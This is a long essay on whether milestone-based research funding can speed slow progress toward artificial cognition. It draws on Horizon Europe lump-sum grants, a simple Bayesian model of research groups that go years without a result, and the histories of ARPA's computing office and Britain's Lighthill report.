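# Can slow progress towards artificial cognition be sped up when breakthroughs cannot be scheduled?

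## Why research breakthroughs are hard to schedule

Public funders usually pay for research according to a plan. Applicants describe the work, the results they expect and the date they expect each one, and the funder releases money as the work proceeds. This suits projects whose steps are familiar, but it suits research on artificial cognition (machines that perceive, learn, reason and act flexibly) much less well. For most of that field's history, the most important results depended on ideas nobody had thought of yet. Funders therefore need to know whether they can speed up a slow field when nobody can schedule its breakthroughs.

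People who ask whether slow progress towards artificial cognition can be sped up tend to face near deadlines while working towards a distant goal. In *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics*, Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues listed what a robot would need in visual perception, architecture, learning and innate competence, and judged some of those requirements "still a very long way off". A laboratory that agrees must still tell its funder what it will finish by month eighteen.

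Progress in AI as a whole is no longer slow. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that by mid-2026 the leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, had largely saturated. The paper argues that progress is still slow in alignment, interpretability and safety, where researchers do not agree on what would count as success and "one cannot hill-climb toward a summit whose location remains unknown".

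### How a milestone contract works

The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, is a convenient example because it publishes its paperwork. A milestone is a result that researchers promise in their research plan by a stated date. A deliverable is a report, program or demonstration that they must hand over under their contract.

The European Commission's (2021) application form for Horizon Europe asks applicants to divide their project into work packages, lay these out on a Gantt chart (a bar for each task along a calendar) and a Pert chart (a network showing how the tasks connect), and list deliverables, milestones and critical risks. The form's model answers for one imaginary project include "Publication of a scientific discovery on transparent electronics" among the results expected by its end, and a "New breakthrough scientific discovery" among its wider impacts. Presumably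 nobody at the Commission thinks that discoveries can be produced on demand, but the form has a box for them and applicants fill it in.

The European Commission's *How to manage your lump sum grants* (2022, version of June 2026) describes how the Commission pays researchers after awarding a lump-sum grant. The Commission fixes the price of each work package at the start and asks for no cost accounts. The researchers receive an advance, and at the end of each reporting period they describe what they did and mark each work package as complete or incomplete. A Commission officer assesses the report, and the Commission can also call a review, which compares the work with the plan using deliverables, milestones and reports. If the officer rejects a work package, the Commission withholds its share of the money until the researchers finish the work and declare it again.

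### The argument against dates

In *EU science funding milestones miss the mark* (2005), Riitta Hari and Pertti Hari complained that EU funding was blurring the border between science and research-and-development work. Both were scientists in Finland who had run large research teams, and one had coordinated a large European facility for nine years. They wrote that milestones originated in development work and suit it, but that the important discoveries in science are unpredictable. They called anyone who professes to know, three or even five years beforehand, which experiment will break new ground "suspect, to say the least". They likened science to orienteering, where the runner picks a path as the terrain changes, rather than to a marathon along a marked road. J. C. R. Licklider had made a similar complaint about milestones at the US Defense Department's computing research office.

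Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. When researchers write a plan, the ideas that a breakthrough will need do not yet exist.
2. Visible progress is non-monotonic: it stalls or goes backwards at times, so that being further along does not always look better.
3. The plan must name results and dates all the same.
4. Applicants can therefore promise results they already know how to get, which means safe work, or they can invent dates for results they do not know how to get, which means fiction.
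5. Reviewers compare the group with its plan. A group that is close to a breakthrough and a group that is lost may both have nothing to show, and reviewers take the silence for failure.

If all this holds, dated contracts steer money away from the work most likely to produce a breakthrough.

Backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, illustrates the claim about missing ideas. Lotfi and colleagues trace its mathematical core to a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical error analysis, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied such techniques to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis while trying to model political forecasting. No AI funder in 1965 could have planned for either thesis. Researchers can also fail to see the importance of their own work. *Transformative research focus considered harmful* (Cooper and Licato, 2022) cites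 a survey of 72 highly cited ecologists, only four of whom had realised at the proposal stage that their work would transform the field.

Cooper and Licato use Copernicus as an example of progress that looks like regress. His model of the solar system was more elegant than Ptolemy's, but at first it predicted the positions of the planets no better, because Ptolemy's followers had spent centuries adjusting theirs. The historian Thomas Kuhn estimated that the Copernican revolution took about 250 years to complete, so a panel reviewing it after three years could reasonably have been concerned about its progress.

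The evidence that grant applicants over-promise comes mostly from people whose work depends on grants. In a talk titled *A crisis of expectations*, the British roboticist Winfield (2013) told his own profession that over-promising in applications had become almost obligatory. He said only the bravest applicant would admit how hard it is to make significant progress in robot cognition, or that even a successful project might have modest impact. Neither he nor anyone else in this debate offers a count of how many applicants over-promise.

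Stories of rejected breakthroughs are weaker evidence because they leave out the rejected proposals that would have failed. The essayist Aishwarya, who likens present funding to a train schedule, gives the example of the team that discovered how to manufacture human insulin. In 1976 reviewers turned down the team's grant application, saying that nobody could finish such a complex project in three years.

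The claim that reviewers punish silence is the most outdated. Hari and Hari described reviewers who could cut a grant midway over missed milestones. Under the 2026 rules for Horizon Europe, the Commission judges a work package by the activities carried out, and reaching its milestones is "desirable but not a requirement". If a method does not work and the researchers can find no substitute, the Commission pays for the part they did. Cuts are rare. *Simplification in Horizon Europe* (Vergara, 2026) reports on 1,319 lump-sum grants that had closed by April 2026. The Commission paid 96% of them in full and rejected some of the work in 2%. Only thirteen cases involved departures from the work plan, such as unfinished work. Lump-sum grants account for half of the programme's budget for 2026 and 2027, and the Commission proposes to make them the default from 2028.

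So a European researcher today runs little risk of losing money over a failed experiment. The remaining pressure comes at the application stage, where researchers who are honest about the uncertainty compete with those who present confident plans. Payment records cannot show how many people made their plans less ambitious before applying.

### What three silent years tell a funder

A short grant can reveal little about how good a research group is, because even a good group may not make a breakthrough during it. If a group has an 8% chance of a breakthrough each year (an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real one for any field), its chance of having none in three years is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or 78%. Its chance of success is therefore 22% over a three-year grant, compared with 57% over ten years.

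The funder, moreover, does not know which groups are this good. Let half of all groups be capable of the breakthrough, with the 8% chance above, and let the other half be incapable, with no chance at all. Before any work starts, the probability that a given group is capable is 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability after *n* silent years:

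P(capable | *n* silent years) = 0.92ⁿ / (0.92ⁿ + 1)

| Years of silence | Chance that a capable group would have succeeded by now | Probability that a silent group is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 44% |
| 5 | 34% | 40% |
| 10 | 57% | 30% |
| 20 | 81% | 16% |

Three years without a breakthrough lower the funder's estimate of the chance that a group is capable from 50% to 44%, which is little reason to act. A funder who ends every grant that has produced no breakthrough after three years cuts off all the incapable groups, but also 78% of the capable ones. The economist Gustavo Manso has formally modeled why tolerating early failure can be worthwhile.

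A funder can work around this by backing many groups, without predicting how any one of them will do. If each capable group has an 8% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, twenty working independently have a 99% chance of at least one in three years (1 − 0.92⁶⁰). Even if only ten of the twenty are capable and the funder cannot tell which, the chance is still 92%. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Funding Research* that most projects do not pan out, that a few large payoffs can justify the rest, and that a funder reduces the variance by backing many. On this view, it is a mistake to ask each group for a date, because the funder can estimate roughly when the portfolio will produce a breakthrough without one.

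This estimate is weak because it assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. If all twenty groups rely on one approach, and that approach has an even chance of being mistaken, the chance of a breakthrough in three years falls from 99% to about 50%. Adding a hundred more groups with the same approach would not raise it above 50%, because they would all fail if the approach were wrong. Fields do converge on one approach, since researchers train one another, review one another's work and read about the same successes.

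A breakthrough can also be delayed because something it depends on is missing. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of machine translation by neural networks. Researchers had early versions in 1997, but statistical methods dominated the field until computing power, data and training techniques had matured, and neural systems became competitive only around 2014. If twenty well-funded groups had worked on neural translation in 1997, they might well all have failed.

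This makes a lack of results across many groups easy to misread. If one group finds nothing in three years, the funder learns almost nothing about whether its approach is sound. If twenty groups that share an approach find nothing, the probability that the approach is sound drops from 50% to below 1%, provided that everything else it needs is already in place. Otherwise, the approach may be correct but fifteen years too early. A funder who cannot tell an unsound approach from a premature one will abandon both.

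### How often technologies jump

The argument so far assumes that progress comes in leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tries to measure how often that happens. The researchers looked for inventions with a reputation for sudden progress, picked a measurable quantity for each and worked out the earlier rate of improvement. They then calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new data point was. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead.

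Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, produced by 63 separate events. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that the researchers also judged to be a clear break from a well-defined earlier trend. These include the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. Eighteen of the trends had no jump of even ten years.

These counts are rough. The researchers chose trends that they expected to jump, so they offer the result as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The counts also depend heavily on the curve fitted to past data. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven jumps against the researchers' usual linear or exponential trend, but none against a steeper, hyperbolic one. A separate tally, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, put 12 of 50 technologies in its "big" category, which is at least the same order of magnitude.

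The finding for AI weakens arguments that rely heavily on sudden leaps. The rating of the best chess program shows no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 victory in an image-recognition contest turned the field towards deep learning, shows no such jump either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison. On average, large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. But smooth progress is not evidence that anyone planned the ideas behind it. AlexNet's error rate was close to the existing trend, yet the network changed what most of the field worked on.

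One of the ten big jumps shows how steady progress can go unnoticed until it produces a breakthrough. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about the speed of a fast ocean liner. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next sixteen years, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic because none could cover the roughly 1,600 miles. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the best liner. A funder could have seen the crossing approaching by tracking aeroplanes' range, but not by tracking crossing times.

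Breakthroughs in superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, came with less warning. Physicists took the 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later a related one did so above 90 kelvin. It is hard to think of a milestone a funder could have set in 1980 that would have helped them foresee these discoveries.

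### The case for the funder

Hari and Hari agree with funders that research spends a great deal of citizens' money and that everybody, scientists included, has a right to expect it to be used wisely. Rotolo (2025) reports in *Lump sum* that after the European Court of Auditors' annual reports for 2019 and 2020, there was wide agreement that the EU's research programmes had to reduce their financial error rate. Lump-sum grants are a key part of the response. Their supporters less often mention that these grants make the research plan more important, because once the Commission stops checking receipts, the main thing left to check is whether the researchers did the planned work.

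Politicians apply cruder pressure. From 1975 to 1988 the US senator William Proxmire gave "Golden Fleece Awards" to publicly funded research he thought absurd. Aishwarya blames such mockery for a lasting preference for projects that are easy to defend. That may be right, but officials have to defend their budgets before a legislature, and without evidence it is hard to argue for waiting another seven years.

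If over-promising is as common as Winfield believed, a funder who drops all checks rewards whoever exaggerates most. He added that robotics had so few accepted benchmarks that a team could spend three years on a new robot and be unable to show that it was better than those that existed at the start. Researchers who over-promised were rarely held to account, and he feared that funders would eventually lose patience and shut down whole research initiatives. On this view, small, regular checks protect a field from such a shutdown.

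Some projects should also stop. In the worked example, half the groups will never succeed, and a funder who supports everyone for ten years spends half the money on them. Reviews looked useless in that calculation because reviewers could observe only whether a breakthrough had happened. They become more useful when reviewers can also look for an intermediate sign. Suppose 80% of capable groups would show a particular partial result within three years, but only 30% of incapable ones would. The absence of that result lowers the probability that a group is capable from 50% to 22%, about as much as fifteen years without a breakthrough would. The value of reviews then depends on finding signs that distinguish capable groups from incapable ones, as range did for aeroplanes. Aaron Sloman, one of the cognitive roboticists quoted above, proposed building milestones for a child-like robot from a very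 large number of carefully designed scenarios in *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*.

Reviews can also catch neglect, which the unpredictability of discovery does not excuse. In one of the Commission's examples of work it will not pay for, a consortium found its project more expensive than planned and stopped part of the work without telling anyone.

Hari and Hari would instead identify the best teams and fund them at risk, as a venture capitalist might, for as long as they stay productive, since they consider past achievement the best predictor of future success. They say, from their own experience and without data, that this is fair to scientists at every stage, but a newcomer has little past achievement to judge. Productivity also has to mean something a funder can observe every few years, which brings back the problem of the silent group.

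### The ordinary work underneath

A funder who thinks breakthroughs matter most may decide to ask only for breakthroughs. Cooper and Licato, a philosopher and a computer scientist, think that American agencies have done roughly this, and that it backfires. The National Science Foundation asks reviewers how far each proposal explores "potentially transformative concepts". An announcement from the Pentagon office that funds AI research excluded work that mainly yields "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of the art".

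Their objection comes from Kuhn, who called the slow elaboration of an accepted theory "normal science" and held that revolutions depend on it, because researchers find out where a theory fails only by working it out in detail. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photograph of DNA, which helped to reveal the double helix, came out of incremental advances in crystallography, and only people who knew the existing theory well could interpret it. Tycho Brahe contributed a long series of unusually accurate observations, and a proposal to do the same today would risk being labelled "incremental".

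Cooper and Licato think the pressure to look revolutionary has damaged work on cognitive architectures, which are computational models of the whole human mind. Such a model has to be extended patiently over decades. They suspect that researchers instead give every slight variation a catchy new name, leaving an unwieldy number of architectures whose relations to one another nobody can work out. They propose separating the two kinds of funding. Programmes for normal science would no longer require research to be transformative and would make up a much larger share of funding opportunities, while the money for transformative research would stay at its present level.

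Researchers can honestly schedule much of their ordinary work, at least roughly, including collecting data, repeating experiments and applying a known method to a new problem. This complicates the case against setting dates, because most laboratories do both what Hari and Hari call science and what they call development. A robotics group may be able to promise a data set by month twelve but not the idea that will make sense of it.

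Cooper and Licato acknowledge that they cannot determine from Kuhn's examples how much ordinary work a breakthrough needs or which contract suits it. A 2007 report for the National Science Foundation said that any new initiative for transformative research should be treated and assessed as an experiment. Almost fifteen years later, Cooper and Licato could find no clear public verdict on whether the initiative had worked. To their knowledge, no Defense Department research office released the reviews behind its choices or its later analyses of how projects had turned out. In 2005, Hari and Hari had similarly asked for a large funder to apply open-minded scientific criteria and strict development criteria side by side and follow the results for the long term.

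## ARPA's computing office, 1962–1975: from funding people to funding plans

The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) was part of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). In the 1960s it gave computing researchers large sums with few stated objectives, but by 1975 it was asking the same laboratories for plans, milestones and military uses. Nobody ran the side-by-side trial that Hari and Hari wanted, but this change came close to one by accident. IPTO's grantees helped to create interactive computing, much of early AI and the forerunner of the internet, so the office is a natural example for anyone who prefers funding people to funding projects. Funding people means giving a researcher or laboratory money for several years without fixing the projects in advance, while funding projects means paying for a described piece of work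 with stated results and dates.

### An expert with a chequebook

In 1962 ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, brought in J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had argued two years earlier that people and computers should work as partners. Ruina wanted to know what computers could do besides calculate. Licklider's official subject was command and control, the systems through which commanders gather information and give orders. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, an admiring history of the office, quotes him as later admitting that the program "really wasn't a command and control research program". He funded interactive computing because he believed command and control would depend on it, though he knew that specialists in the field disagreed. He had two years to show progress, and he recalled that his superiors spent little time "heckling" him.

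Licklider looked for the best people interested in the subject and gave them money. Vannevar Bush, who ran US government research during the Second World War, had recommended much the same for basic science in 1945. According to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025), the office's director or one of its programme managers (the officials who choose, steer and end projects) might telephone a researcher to suggest some work. If the two agreed, the researcher sent in a proposal that ARPA had in effect already approved.

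The sums were large for the field. The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI had cost the Rockefeller Foundation $7,500, and MIT's first AI group started a year later with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. IPTO gave MIT $2.3 million a year for Project MAC, which mainly studied time-sharing, a way for several people to use one computer at once. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), roughly a third of that, about $770,000 a year, went to AI research "with few specific objectives". The other main AI centres were the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University), Stanford University and, from 1966, the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

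Directors also picked their own successors. When Licklider left in 1964 after eighteen months, he chose Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old computer-graphics researcher. Sutherland chose Robert Taylor, who brought in Lawrence Roberts. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI at Carnegie, said the men who ran the office "were ourselves" and could argue with researchers on an "absolutely even field".

That closeness let IPTO avoid the problem of the silent group, because a director who knew the subject and talked to the researchers all year could recognise a promising partial result.

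### What the money bought

IPTO's directors usually had a destination in mind, though seldom a date. The National Research Council and Gilliam between them trace these results to the office's money:

| Result | How far anyone had planned it |
|---|---|
| Time-sharing and interactive computing | Licklider's aim from the start. The AI researcher John McCarthy had proposed time-sharing before IPTO existed. |
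| Interactive computer graphics | A direction Licklider chose when he recruited Sutherland. |
| The ARPANET, forerunner of the internet | A defined project under Roberts, with a contract for which companies competed. |
| Shakey, a mobile robot | SRI set out to build it. The work that lasted, in automatic planning and machine vision, came from problems the builders had to solve on the way. |
| DENDRAL, a program that deduces the structure of molecules from chemical data | Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues began it in 1965, partly with NASA money, to study scientific reasoning. It led to the commercial "expert systems" of the 1980s, which were no part of that aim. |
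| A generation of trained researchers | Licklider wanted a research community, and student numbers at the main centres grew quickly. |

The ARPANET counts against the claim that IPTO's history proves plans do harm. Frank Heart, who led the work at the contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, recalled that the network went from contract award to a running system in nine months. His colleague Alexander McKenzie praised ARPA for not asking the company for monthly spending reports or a justification of every purchase. The company was free to decide how to build the network, but the goal was clear to everyone.

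Roland and Shiman write that AI took longer to produce useful results than time-sharing, graphics or networking, and that IPTO "kept faith with the field nonetheless". AI researchers needed better tools than existed and had to invent them, and such by-products made up much of what AI research gave the rest of computing.

Some of the most celebrated early AI work was done without IPTO's support. The Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in mathematical logic, dates from 1956, and by 1958 McCarthy was developing LISP, for decades a leading programming language in AI. Both came from small groups with modest military funding, which McCarthy's group at MIT received through a verbal agreement. This is decent evidence for leaving good people alone, but it also suggests they did not always need large grants.

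### Conditions tighten

The change began inside the office when Roberts, who became director in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own line in the budget. Until then, much of the AI money had been part of larger efforts such as Project MAC, where outsiders had little reason to notice it. Roberts now had to justify this spending to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress, so he needed interim reports and tangible results from the laboratories.

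Congress added to the pressure that November. The Vietnam War had made many Americans uneasy about the military's influence on universities, and Senator Mike Mansfield won a restriction on defence research. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Defense Department from spending money authorised by that Act on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

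The Mansfield Amendment had almost no immediate effect at ARPA, though historians often treat it as the end of free research there. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, to see how officials had applied it. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the Defense Department reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, all from the Army, Navy or Air Force. The Navy, for example, gave up a fourteen-year study of preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not stay in the service long enough. ARPA judged all 403 of its projects relevant. Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could pass if someone found the proper phrases.

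Elsewhere the department was stricter than it needed to be. Physics Today reported in July 1970 that officials were applying the test to money left over from earlier years, which the law did not cover, and that the House Armed Services Committee now thought the provision "fraught with danger". The magazine had reported that February that campus researchers also worried they might have to defend their work to militant students if they called it militarily relevant.

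The amendment became law on 19 November 1969, not in 1973 as some accounts say, and its strict test covered only the money for fiscal year 1970. In October 1970 the U.S. Congress used a looser phrase, "a potential relationship", in *Public Law 91-441* (1970) for research that defence contractors carried out on their own account. Congress wrote the looser test into permanent law for all defence research in 1988, according to the *2020 US Code* (2020). The most likely explanation for the later date is that people remember the pressure rather than the law, and AI researchers felt most of that pressure from about 1973 onwards.

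Roberts felt some of it earlier. He recalled that the amendment forced his office to produce "considerable paperwork" and take on more development work so that it could defend its mix of research and development. His staff stressed possible impact over theory in their submissions to Congress on AI. But he also said that ARPA found extra money for the applications and did not cut his budget for basic research. For a few years, then, the plans became more military while much of the underlying research continued.

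### Milestones for Stanford

Licklider returned to run the office in January 1974 and found he had much less freedom to start new work. ARPA's director was now Stephen Lukasik. According to Licklider, Lukasik did not consider a document without milestones to be a proposal, and probably believed "the more milestones, the better the proposal".

Licklider does not give Lukasik's reasons, but the agency's recent past suggests some. In *Introduction*, Windham and Van Atta describe ARPA in the late 1960s as a troubled agency that a deputy defence secretary had wanted to abolish. It had also spent a decade on Project AGILE, a secret programme supporting the war in Vietnam, which they call poorly managed and which ARPA's directors knew little about. Lukasik thought AGILE was an embarrassment and closed it. After dealing with a programme that had almost no oversight, he may well have wanted things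 in writing.

The dispute was sharpest over a proposal from Stanford. Licklider thought it "great from an ideational point of view", but it lacked what ARPA now required, so Stanford had to restructure it completely and add milestones. Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory later said of milestones in basic research that "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

Earnest's remark is hard to dispute, but the episode is weaker evidence than it looks because Licklider describes only what happened to the document, not the research. Stanford may have dropped its riskier ideas to satisfy Lukasik, or it may equally have invented some dates, received the funding and continued the same research.

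### The Easter message

George Heilmeier, an engineer who had led the invention of the liquid crystal display at the electronics company RCA, took over ARPA in January 1975. Licklider was soon worried enough to write a long message to the heads of the main AI groups. He began it on Easter Sunday, added to it over the next few days after meetings with Heilmeier, and sent it on 2 April. SAILDART (1975), an archive of the Stanford laboratory's files, has the full text.

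Licklider wrote that ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over more than ten years, and that it was natural for a director to ask what national defence had got out of it. Most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO could point to DENDRAL, to MACSYMA (a program for algebra) and to programming techniques that had spread well beyond AI. But Licklider thought defence officials really wanted to know "where are the intelligent weapon systems?"

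Heilmeier had his own list of things computers might do for the military, which included reading Morse code through noise, helping with sonar, solving the Defense Department's software problem and, if the services had a clear use for it, understanding speech. Licklider's list included automatic interpretation of photographs and conversation with computers in natural, continuous speech. The two lists overlapped more than the tone of the message suggests. The men differed in that Heilmeier wanted to know who in the department needed each thing and would pay for it now.

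By that Tuesday, Licklider had definite instructions. ARPA would stop funding AI in an "open-ended stream-of-research way" and would redirect most of the work to testing whether AI could meet real defence needs. It hoped that the National Science Foundation or another agency would take over more of the basic research. ARPA would not reduce the total budget for AI and related work, but the same money had to cover applications too. Some contracts would run for only six months or so during the change.

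The change soon affected researchers. That August ARPA told McCarthy, by then at Stanford, that his latest proposal cost far more than the agency had budgeted. Headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, because programs that understood mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". It did like how he had reoriented the computer vision work.

Licklider planned to return to MIT in September, and he had also feared that Heilmeier might replace him with someone strongly oriented to applications. Heilmeier chose David Russell, an Army colonel who had been working with Licklider in the office. This ended the custom of each office director naming his successor.

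### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier read every ARPA order, the last document before the agency committed money, after some of his predecessors had stopped doing so. He and his staff also agreed on a standard set of questions, which they called the Catechism. In his interview, DARPA's *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), he gave them roughly as follows:

- What are you trying to do? (No jargon.)
- How do people do it now, and what limits them?
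- What is new in your approach, and why might it work?
- If it succeeds completely, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how do you plan to reduce them?
- How long will it take, and what will it cost?
- What are the "midterm and final exams"?

Any researcher ought to be able to answer most of these questions, but the last two are harder because they require a date and a test. A team building a radio can supply both. McCarthy could say what he was trying to do and why it might work, but he could not have said when a computer would have common sense, and any date he gave would have been made up. Gilliam points out that none of the questions was new to the agency. Heilmeier's innovation was to insist on a thorough answer to every one, which he did with "draconian enthusiasm", according to Roland and Shiman.

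Heilmeier recalled that AI researchers sent him no interesting proposals and no reports that let him judge their progress, yet expected the money to continue. One visitor from a university told him that his job was to get them the funds and that he should not be asking questions. Heilmeier decided that ARPA would fund good ideas, wherever they came from, rather than universities as such. He was also fighting Congress for every dollar and needed to show useful results from AI.

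This is one man's recollection after thirty years, but Licklider's message supports much of it. He conceded that IPTO had always been weak at connecting its work with the rest of the Defense Department, and that basic research could not thrive while "playing so much to itself". He ended by proposing that the office build a large engineering and applications wing.

Heilmeier described the eventual settlement as a bargain in which researchers would work on some near-term problems and ARPA would go on paying for basic research. One group used AI to identify Morse operators by their style of keying, and another used it to pick out submarines from sonar traces. He judged both "reasonably successful".

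The project Heilmeier was proudest of, ARPA's development of the first stealth aircraft, helps to explain his confidence in plans. He wanted the plane in the air within two years. The engineers already knew the central principle, which was to give up aerodynamic performance in exchange for a small radar signature, and they used the F-16 fighter's flight control system rather than invent one. Asked in an interview about regrets, Heilmeier said he might have spent more time on computer science, where "there were inventions that had to be made" and the work took longer. The researchers had made a similar complaint.

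Licklider also mellowed, saying some years later that Heilmeier had seemed "dead against AI" at first, but that he might have misjudged Heilmeier and wished he had been more patient with him. Heilmeier wanted to understand AI as he understood liquid crystals. Licklider doubted anyone could, but thought a presentation designed for a physicist would have helped. By the time Licklider said this, Heilmeier was promoting AI at Texas Instruments.

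### What the change cost

The National Research Council found that under the new regime the flow of AI money to the main centres, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not "even diminish much", although ARPA asked for more in return. SRI fared worse because it had committed heavily to robotics, and ARPA moved money out of that field. Prices were also rising fast, so a level budget bought less each year.

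The effect of the milestones is hard to separate from that of the budget. Robert Fossum, a later DARPA director, told Congress that the agency's funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. The decline began five years before Heilmeier arrived, so any pressure laboratories felt in 1975 may have come as much from the budget as from the Catechism. The strictness also did not last. Fossum raised spending on basic computing research to persuade Robert Kahn, an architect of the ARPANET, to run IPTO from 1979. IPTO's budget had reached $82 million by 1982, a year before DARPA announced its much larger Strategic Computing programme.

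The open style also had drawbacks for people outside the favoured centres. Departments without one of the large grants complained that IPTO had unfairly overlooked them. The National Research Council describes a two-tier system, with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and SRI at the top and universities such as Massachusetts, Texas and Rutgers below. The laboratories that Licklider backed did very well, but this cannot show that he chose the right people, because those laboratories also had the best computers and could attract the students, and nobody knows what the others would have done with the money.

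DARPA has since softened the part of Heilmeier's regime that researchers disliked most. Its managers still ask his questions, but according to Windham and Van Atta, they expect research plans to change and do not hold teams to milestones that no longer make sense. The managers still debate each year whether the work is making progress, as Licklider's office did, but they no longer pretend that anyone knew at the start whether it would.

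Another decade of Licklider's methods would probably not have produced machine intelligence by 1985. In the early 1980s Kahn estimated that computers would have to become about a thousand times more powerful before they could truly approach AI applications. If he was roughly right, no contract ARPA wrote in 1975, with or without milestones, could have closed that gap. A looser contract, though, might have kept more of SRI's roboticists at work while they waited for the hardware.

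## Britain, 1973–1988: the Lighthill report and the Alvey programme

IPTO's directors came from the community they funded. In Britain the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science, asked an outsider to judge AI. James Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluids, who claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to him in September 1971, according to the archival history by Agar (2020), *What is science for?*

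Applications for AI research had become so numerous, and came from so many disciplines, that the council wanted a general view of the field. Edinburgh, which had one of the two main British groups (the other was at Sussex), was also pressing the council for a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used.

Lighthill agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and conversation. He later charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. He finished his survey in July 1972. The SRC published it the next year with replies from four scientists, and the collection is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The published version has no costed recommendations and none of his comments on particular British projects.

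### Automation, brains and the bridge between them

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading printed characters or assembling products.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** models that help psychologists and biologists understand brains.
- **B, the "bridge", or "building robots":** machines and programs that imitate human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job or modelling a real brain.

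He thought A and C had clear aims and some respectable results. He thought work in B was worth doing only if it helped A and C, and he judged that it was failing. Without a bridge between A and C, he saw no single field to fund, and he expected AI to break up over the next 25 years. Agar noted the irony that Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group, had drawn much the same map in his own survey for the SRC in the mid-1960s, including a bridge with a question mark on it.

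Lighthill mainly objected that discoveries had nowhere in the field "produced the major impact that was then promised". He particularly criticized machine translation, where funders had spent enormous sums for little useful result. In 1972, scientists he respected were still writing to him to predict an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and machines smarter than people by 2000. He thought it fair to hold the failure of earlier predictions against the people making these.

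He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the tendency of possibilities to multiply faster than any computer can search them. If a program has *n* options at each step and looks *r* steps ahead, it faces *n*ʳ paths. With thirty options, four steps give 810,000 paths and eight give about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two steps further. A heuristic, or rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising options, helps far more. If it cuts the options at each step from thirty to three, the eight-step search shrinks to 6,561 paths.

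Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but people had to supply them from their own knowledge of a narrow subject. DENDRAL succeeded because its builders had given it a great deal of chemical knowledge. He admired Terry Winograd's new program, which discussed toy blocks on a table-top in English, but it was slow and needed a large computer even for such a narrow subject. He doubted that the method could extend to a much wider world.

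### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wanted the B in Lighthill's category B to stand for "basic". He wrote that researchers in this category were studying what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not those mechanisms were useful or found in brains. He considered the failure of wild forecasts irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had found, and thought nobody could yet know how far or how soon heuristics would overcome the combinatorial explosion.

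John McCarthy made a similar case in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to deal with it. Lighthill had complained that after 25 years chess programs played only as well as experienced amateurs. McCarthy replied that he did not see "how to set a date by which this problem must be solved". Les Earnest, his colleague at Stanford, said the same about milestones for a single laboratory.

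McCarthy also conceded that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how. He acknowledged that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates, and that their schemes had turned out not to be general. He called the field "only moderately successful" so far.

Michie objected to the inquiry's method. Lighthill had listed leading Americans among his sources, but had only read their papers and not asked for their opinions. Michie compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He wanted the SRC to let researchers choose their own problems and judge them by whether they advanced computer programming.

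The other two contributors were closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and thought AI was too vague a label to have a policy about. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh shared Lighthill's doubts about robots as technology, but valued AI because it forced psychologists to state their theories precisely enough to run as computer programs.

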